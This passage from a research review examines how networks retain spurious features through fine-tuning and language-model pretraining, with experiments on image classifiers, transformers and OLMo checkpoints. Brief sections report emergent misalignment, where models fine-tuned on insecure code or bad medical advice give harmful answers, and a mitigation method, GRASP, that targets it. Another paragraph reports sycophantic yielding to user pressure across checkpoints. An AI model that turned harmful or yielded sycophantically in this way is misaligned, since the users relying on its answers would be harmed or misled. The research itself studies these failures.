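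Yang and colleagues found that penalising large weights and adding random noise to the training images both reduced reliance on rare patterns, but limiting the size of each gradient did not. Noise probably works because it gives every pixel values unrelated to the label, which penalises large weights on pixels that are otherwise blank. Adding noise might therefore also help when someone deletes examples and continues training.

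### Fine-tuning on data that lack the feature

Unlike refitting, fine-tuning all the layers can also change the encoder. But if the new data do not contain the spurious feature, fine-tuning has the same problem as deletion.

Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet after adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They then adapted the network to other image datasets that didn't contain the square, either by fitting a new last layer or by training all the layers. To measure how much the adapted network relied on the square, they added it to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

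The square still caused errors in both cases, though fewer when all the layers had been trained. Adding it to more of the original dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but the number of pictures with the square did not predict how much sensitivity remained after fine-tuning. The result for full fine-tuning also depends on the architecture, since the other networks Salman and colleagues tested were more resistant to the square than the ResNet-18.

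Naturally occurring spurious features also persisted after fine-tuning. In one experiment, every dog in the original training data appeared with people, and no cat did. After fine-tuning on 485 cats and 485 dogs pictured without people, the network was still highly sensitive to the presence of people. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues started with a standard ImageNet network, which associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has no fences, but overlaying the pattern on CIFAR-10 test images still shifted the network's predictions towards one class. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights did not show this effect.

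In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) measured how heavily a network can still rely on a spurious feature after fine-tuning. They drew a small box on CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class, trained a ResNet-18 on these images, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows their results when 80% of the original training images had boxes. The last column shows how often the network chose the class indicated by the box when the image behind it was replaced with one from another class; random guessing would give 10%.

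| Second stage of training | Accuracy, no box | Accuracy, box in the right place | Accuracy, box in a random place | Answer follows the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| All layers, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |
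| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

The network fine-tuned at a small learning rate and the one in the bottom row are equally accurate on clean images. Only the tests with boxes show that one network's predictions still follow the box almost everywhere, while the other's are unaffected by it. Accuracy on clean data is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning has removed a spurious feature.

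Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, probably because the data differed. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on images where half the backgrounds were misleading, while these 2,500 images contained no misleading boxes. Fitting a last layer to them does not penalize the use of neurons that respond to both a box and an object.

Lubana and colleagues found two exceptions in longer runs of 100 epochs. The first was a large learning rate, which made the network ignore the box. This is consistent with Barsbey and colleagues' finding that large learning rates help under ERM. But a large learning rate can also destroy useful features from the first stage, leaving little advantage over training from scratch. The second exception was a network whose original training images all had boxes. It had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to change to classify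 images without boxes. A network that had already learned some object features could use them to classify the clean images without changing its response to boxes.

In these experiments, whether fine-tuning changed the features a network used was related to the geometry of the loss. Two networks are linearly connected if blending their weights, in any proportion, never gives a loss above the straight line between their own losses. Networks fine-tuned at small learning rates were linearly connected to the originals and used the same features. When the loss of the blended networks did rise above that line, the networks before and after fine-tuning used different features.

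Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two networks always implies that they use different features, and they prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Networks with no barrier between them can also use different features, so the absence of a barrier between the original and fine-tuned models suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fine-tuned model still relies on the spurious feature.

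The paper's own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier between the old weights and the new ones. It adds two terms to the loss on clean images. One term raises the loss on images with boxes, up to a limit, at points between the two sets of weights. The other brings each class's average representations with and without boxes closer together, so that the network ignores the box specifically.

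The method needs the original images as well as the clean ones, and it does not always succeed. On a 100-class version where 90% of the training images had a cue, the model's answers still followed the cue 46.0% of the time. The second term acts directly on the encoder's representation, but the results cover only the model's outputs, so a classifier might still be able to detect the box from that representation.

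### Fine-tuning on data that break the correlation

Salman and colleagues also added the yellow square to the new data, spread evenly across the classes so that it did not predict the class. When they trained all the layers on these data, the network stopped relying on the square. When they trained only a new last layer, the network still relied on it to some extent.

This is the clearest comparison of the two approaches, because the data were the same and only the number of trainable layers differed. It also shows a limit of last-layer retraining that does not appear in Waterbirds. In the toy bird network, the encoder produces separate outputs, b for the bird and s for the background, so a new last layer can give s zero weight. If the encoder produced only the sum b + s, no last layer could separate them. An encoder trained on dogs with yellow squares may well use some of the same neurons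 for the dogs and the squares.

Salman and colleagues found a similar result with faces. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photographs, in which 80% of the old faces were male and 80% of the young ones were female. They then fitted a new last layer on equal numbers of men and women, with age balanced in both groups. The network was still more likely to label men as old.

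This seems to conflict with the large gain Kirichenko and colleagues got on CelebA, the source of both sets of photographs, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. Hair colour is probably easier to separate from gender than apparent age is. Salman and colleagues looked for any remaining effect of gender, and a network can improve greatly on its worst group while some effect remains.

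Their success with the yellow square concerns only the network's outputs. They did not test whether a classifier could still detect the square in the fully fine-tuned network's representation, so the encoder may still represent the square.

### How easily an old behaviour returns

Fine-tuning can completely change a network's outputs without removing the mechanism that produced the old ones. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained some of the transformers and built others by translating a program directly into weights, so that they knew exactly what those networks could do before fine-tuning.

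In one task, the researchers take a network that can count one letter in a string, for example "a", and fine-tune it to count another, such as "b". They can plant a spurious feature by making the number of b's exceed the number of a's by the same amount in every fine-tuning string. If the difference is always two, the network can keep counting a's and add two. It will then give the right answer on the fine-tuning data but the wrong one on any string where the difference isn't two.

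Jain and colleagues call the small added step a wrapper, and they often found it in a few components in the later half of the network. Deleting a few weights or neurons removed the wrapper, and the network went back to its original task. A linear classifier could still read the original answers from the fine-tuned network, and a little further training on the original kind of data restored the old behaviour. The researchers confirmed the main pattern in language models trained on simple children's stories.

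These experiments apply to removing spurious features only by analogy, because the spurious feature was in the fine-tuning data and the ability that survived was a legitimate one. But the mechanism does not depend on that difference. If fine-tuning teaches a network to ignore a spurious feature by adding a step after the network computes it, the feature remains available. Later training on biased data could then make the network rely on the feature again faster than it first learned to. Jain and colleagues tested only small learning rates, typically between a tenth and a thousandth of those in the original training, so larger ones might have a greater effect.

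### Fine-tuning on data that keep the correlation

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined chest X-rays with text stamped in the corner, such as a hospital label. A classifier could predict the diagnosis from this text if some hospitals have more patients with a disease than others.

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads determine how much information it takes from each patch. One of the 144 heads in a standard network concentrated on the top left corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as affected if the head gave that corner more than twice as much attention as the centre, where the lungs are, and 123 of 200 images were affected. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs increased 1.52-fold in the affected images and hardly changed in the others.

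Fine-tuning on 200 images barely altered this pattern. Of the 123 affected images, 122 were still affected after fine-tuning only the last two layers, and 121 after fine-tuning all the layers. Four new images also became affected after full fine-tuning, bringing the total to 125.

Partial fine-tuning changed only the last two of the model's 12 layers, so it could not affect the attention head in layer 8. The head's attention should have stayed exactly the same on every image, and the one image where it changed probably reflects some detail of the procedure. Only full fine-tuning tests whether training can change the head.

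Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the behaviour persists because the text still predicts the diagnosis in the fine-tuning data, so the loss never penalises the network for using it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by fine-tuning on images without text. The head also behaved this way before the network was trained on any X-rays, so it cannot have learned the behaviour from diagnoses. It may simply respond to high contrast in a corner.

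A simpler explanation is that the head has little effect on the answers. When the researchers switched it off in two classifiers already fine-tuned on X-rays, 5.0% and 0.5% of the predictions changed, and predictions for affected images were not significantly more likely to change than those for other images. There was still no significant difference when they switched off two more heads as well. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. But the result would be the same if the classifiers ignored the text, and then there would also be no reason for fine-tuning to alter the head. Painting over the text and recording the diagnosis, instead of the attention, would help to decide between these explanations. The study shows that the network still attends to a potentially spurious feature, but not that its outputs rely on it.

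If the only available fine-tuning data contain a spurious correlation, another option is to restrict what the network can learn from them. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, a method of this kind for language models, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They treat the malicious character behind the code as the spurious feature. In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on the same kind of code presented as teaching material did not have this effect.

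GRASP works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the total change in each weight matrix, ΔW.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each ΔW. This consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, each of length one.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, return to the original and fine-tune again, replacing each gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would strengthen the pattern. For example, if u and v both pointed along the first coordinate, the subtraction would set the top left entry of G to zero and leave the other entries unchanged.

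The method requires no labels for the spurious feature, but it has to assume that the strongest pattern is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how well u and v match the true spurious directions, where 1 is a perfect match. With plenty of data, the match is at least:

1 − 2R/√r

R is the strength of the task's average gradient relative to the spurious feature's, and r is the number of distinct directions the task's gradient is spread across. If R = 0.1 and r = 25, the match is at least 0.96. If the two gradients are equally strong (R = 1) and r = 4, the bound is zero, so it doesn't guarantee any match.

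In three tests of models' outputs, GRASP reduced the unwanted effects of fine-tuning. It eliminated the misaligned answers caused by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. It reduced misaligned answers about fivefold in a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It also more than halved the political drift of a model fine-tuned on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts.

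Gilligan-Lee and colleagues deliberately leave the original model's use of the feature alone, because the feature may be useful for other tasks. GRASP therefore prevents new reliance on a feature, but would not remove a reliance on yellow squares that the model had already learned in pretraining. GRASP may also work poorly on simple tasks. In a task like Waterbirds, telling two kinds of bird apart might involve only one or two directions, so the strongest pattern in ΔW could be the difference between the birds rather than the spurious feature.

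## Shallow patterns across language-model pretraining checkpoints

Fine-tuning experiments start from a finished model, so they cannot show how its reliance on a shallow pattern changed during its original training. Developers of some language models have published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. These models start from random weights, and most of their training is pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Shallow patterns are often enough to predict the next token. For example, a list that begins 1, 2, 3 usually continues with 4.

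### Sudden switches between patterns and reasoning

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). They wrote prompts in which following a shallow pattern gives a different answer from doing the actual task. The table shows an example from each of five tests.

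| Test | Question | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | 68 − 62, after 32 solved sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 | 33 | 6 |
| Repeated answers | Find a in −25 = −41 + a, after examples whose answer is always 83 | 83 | 16 |
| Flipped labels | Label a favourable film review, after examples that label praise "negative" | positive | negative |
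| Claims that sound false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | no | yes |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

For these tests, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. In the test with successive answers, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was right on 81% of the sums after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A model that could no longer add and had no preference between the answers would score about 50%, so the score of 0% means that the model at 2.19 trillion tokens was following the list.

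In the sixth test, the model receives about 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure and answers questions about that person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the same OLMo 3 model could identify the figure as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

These switches were not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly, or in accuracy on ten common datasets, which was stable. The models had also trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of text given by a standard rule for efficient training, so too little training is an unlikely cause.

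In most of the image and string experiments, reliance on a spurious feature rose early and then either persisted or declined. The OLMo 3 results show that reliance on a shallow pattern can also return after declining, even late in training and while the model is continually trained on new text. A single late checkpoint that passes a test is therefore weak evidence that training has permanently removed the reliance.

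However, these patterns are not spurious features with known groups. Nobody has labelled the pretraining text by whether a pattern gives the right continuation, so there is no known minority share to compare with the 5% in Waterbirds. Continuing a list is also usually correct, so keeping that ability helps the model predict text. The tests also measure only the model's answers, not its concept sensitivity or what its representation contains.

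### Possible causes of the switches

Wen and colleagues call the switches "mode-hopping", and a checkpoint can be in different modes for different tasks. Across checkpoints, accuracy on flipped labels was only moderately correlated between two sets of film reviews (0.43), and the correlation between film reviews and topic labels was near zero. The correlation was strong between paraphrased versions of the same reviews.

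*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports similar instability in how models yield to pressure from a user. A model could yield a lot at two neighbouring checkpoints but mostly on different questions, so an average score can hide changes in what triggers a behaviour. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, the questions where pressure had the largest effect at one checkpoint barely predicted where it would at the next. K2-Horizon was much more consistent.

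Wen and colleagues tested whether the switches were random jitter from individual training steps by training a checkpoint for one more step. The answer probabilities hardly changed, even with a large learning rate. This makes step-by-step jitter unlikely, but small changes could add up over the many steps in 20 billion tokens of training.

They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. If the weights were fluctuating around a steady solution, the average should be closer to that solution than any one checkpoint. Averaging reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. The remaining swings could still be random fluctuation, because averaging five independent fluctuations would leave about 45% of their original spread.

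The size of the change inside the model is also uncertain. Suppose the correct answer's score is 1 higher than the list answer's on every sum, which gives it 73% of their combined probability. If the list answer's score then rises by 2, the correct answer's share falls to 27%, and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The model could have both abilities throughout and change only their relative weight, as when w_b and w_s are nearly equal in the toy bird network. Wen and colleagues found that the switches also appeared in the difference between the two probabilities, so counting answers as right or wrong is not their only cause. But that difference also exaggerates small changes in score when the two answers have similar scores.

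They attribute this to competition for capacity. A model of limited size has to divide its weights between general mechanisms and the shallow ones it learned early, and they suggest that the text in each stretch of training may determine which mechanisms dominate. Larger models did follow the correct task more often. On a letter-counting task where all the examples had the same answer, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model stayed near 0% throughout pretraining, while the 32-billion-parameter model sometimes succeeded.

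A small experiment supports the part of this explanation about the text. Wen and colleagues selected two sets of pretraining text, one that had strengthened list-following in the original run and one that had strengthened arithmetic, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on each. Each set stabilised the behaviour it was selected for, while randomly chosen text left the model switching between the two.

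The evidence for competition over capacity is weaker. Large models had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models after the same amount of computation instead of the same number of tokens, so larger models may do better partly because they use more computation. They did not identify the competing mechanisms inside the models or measure how much capacity each one used. The training text was randomly shuffled, so different stretches should contain nearly the same mixture. If the text causes the switches, either chance differences between stretches or the order of the examples must have a large effect.

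A checkpoint's state can affect the results of later training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Wen and colleagues also gave the same mathematical training to two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3 model. The earlier one, at 4.5 trillion tokens, had done well on their tests, and the later one, at 4.9 trillion, had done badly. After the mathematical training, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one scored 29.8%.

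In a May 2026 version of the study, Wen and colleagues write that the results make them more doubtful about simplicity bias. They tested several measures of how complex a model's internal solution is. At the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with success on their tests were not much higher than the 0.4 for a random measure. This counts against the idea that simpler solutions generalise better, but it does not contradict the finding that networks usually learn simple features first.

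### From word frequency to position to facts

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which the shallow strategies are easier to define. The model is asked, for example, whether France or Brazil is larger. It could use a shallow strategy, such as choosing the country that the training text mentions more often (France) or the country in a particular position in the question. Or it could compare the countries' areas and correctly choose Brazil.

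At each checkpoint, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict the language model's answers from three factors: how often each country had appeared in training so far, the order of the countries in the question, and their true areas. They then left out one factor at a time and measured how much accuracy the statistical model lost, which indicates how closely the answers followed that factor. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, so a language model that always chose by position would be right exactly half the time.

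They first trained small models of 163 million parameters from random weights. Natural text alone did not teach models of this size to compare countries, so they mixed in sentences that stated correct comparisons. The share of these sentences determined which strategies appeared:

| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | lasts until the end | never appears |
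| 0.1% | the same | temporary | appears around step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | absent | appears within 1,000 steps |

In a separate run with 1% comparison sentences, Chan and colleagues left 20% of the country pairs out of those sentences. The model learned to compare those pairs about as well as the others, so memorising pairs does not explain its correct comparisons.

Chan and colleagues next tested whether uneven mentions cause the frequency phase. In the training text of OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models, China appears about 65 times as often as Luxembourg. They selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often and trained new models on it. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it almost disappeared when the comparison sentences also mentioned countries equally often. In that case, the correct comparison appeared earliest and became strongest.

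The researchers changed the data and retrained, which gives better evidence of causation than a correlation across existing models would. But selecting text that mentions small countries also changes the mix of topics, which could affect learning in other ways. In a similar experiment on people's birth years, the distribution in the comparison sentences mattered more, possibly because natural text rarely mentions most of those people.

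The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models, which were trained without added comparison sentences. When comparing country areas, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position and never learned the task. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model at about 400 billion. Across all nine comparison tasks, the largest model skipped some phases but mostly followed the same order.

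Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so frequency is a useful clue to area and fits the definition of a spurious feature. This correlation only partly explains why the models used frequency. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the largest model's answers in eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller or earlier item, even though the more frequent name is usually wrong in those tasks. The model had probably learned a general preference for common words before it learned anything about these questions.

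Language models generally rely on shallow patterns early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with three different architectures. At first, the probability a model gave a word mostly followed the word's overall frequency. Later it depended more on the preceding words, and this shift was greater in larger models. Even late in training, the models still gave common words too much probability.

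Frequency also continued to affect the small models trained by Chan and colleagues. Long after the frequency phase had ended, the models were more accurate when the correct country was the one with more mentions. A strategy can therefore still influence a model's answers after it stops dominating them.

Negation seems to involve a similar early shortcut. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that OLMo 2 models' accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining, then rose and stabilised. The researchers suggest that parts of the model favouring the answer to the un-negated prompt form early.

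The entity-comparison results contain no collapse like the one in OLMo 3. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy stayed between 79% and 87% after about 700 billion tokens. But the checkpoints in this period were 300 to 500 billion tokens apart, so a collapse lasting 20 or 40 billion tokens could easily have fallen between them.

### Checkpoints and fully trained models

A checkpoint saved 20 billion tokens into a longer run differs from a model whose training was planned to end there. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and an intermediate checkpoint comes from before most of that reduction.

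In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20 and 40 billion tokens with a complete learning-rate schedule and compared them with checkpoints at the same token counts in a run planned for 160 billion. They then gave all the models the same brief fine-tuning on mathematics. The last column shows how often at least one of 16 attempts solved an easy mathematics problem.

| Model | Language benchmarks | Mathematics, 16 attempts |
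|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The models scored almost the same on the language benchmarks, but the model from the complete run at 40 billion tokens solved almost twice as many mathematics problems as the checkpoint. Qi and colleagues therefore warn against using checkpoints as substitutes for fully trained smaller models.

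This limits what the switches in OLMo 3 can show about finished models. Lowering the learning rate at 2.19 trillion tokens might have restored the model's arithmetic, or it might have preserved its preference for the list. To find out, researchers could finish training from neighbouring checkpoints with the same falling learning rate and repeat the tests.

### Concept measurements in language models

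No published study appears to have measured concept sensitivity, as Wu and colleagues define it, across a language model's pretraining checkpoints. In the closest study, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They did not choose any of the concepts as a spurious feature.

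Their measure, Concept Energy, also projects the gradient of the loss onto directions that represent a concept. It uses the gradient with respect to the activations and calculates what share of the gradient's squared size lies along those directions. For comparison, the researchers calculate the share along the directions that best predict randomly assigned labels. Concept Energy is the base-2 logarithm of the first share divided by the second, so shares of 4% and 1% would give a value of 2.

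Concept Energy uses shares, so it avoids a serious weakness of concept sensitivity, which can fall just because all the errors shrink. But Concept Energy does not compare clusters of examples, so it cannot separate spurious concepts from useful ones. Wang and colleagues also warn that it is not evidence that a model relies on a concept.

About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the training loss can become sensitive to a concept's directions again after that sensitivity has fallen. This resembles the returning patterns in OLMo 3, but nobody has measured both effects in the same model.

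Two other studies, neither about spurious features, tracked concepts by intervening on activations. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) tested which components of the activations were enough to preserve a model's predictions. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) added concept directions to the activations and found that this changed a model's behaviour more effectively as training progressed.

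In Wang and colleagues' results, the two models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at pretraining steps 256 and 128 and then moved away from them, but a linear model could still recover word frequency from the activations long afterwards. The string networks similarly retained the spurious feature after learning the core one. Word frequency remains useful, however, so retaining it helps the models predict text.
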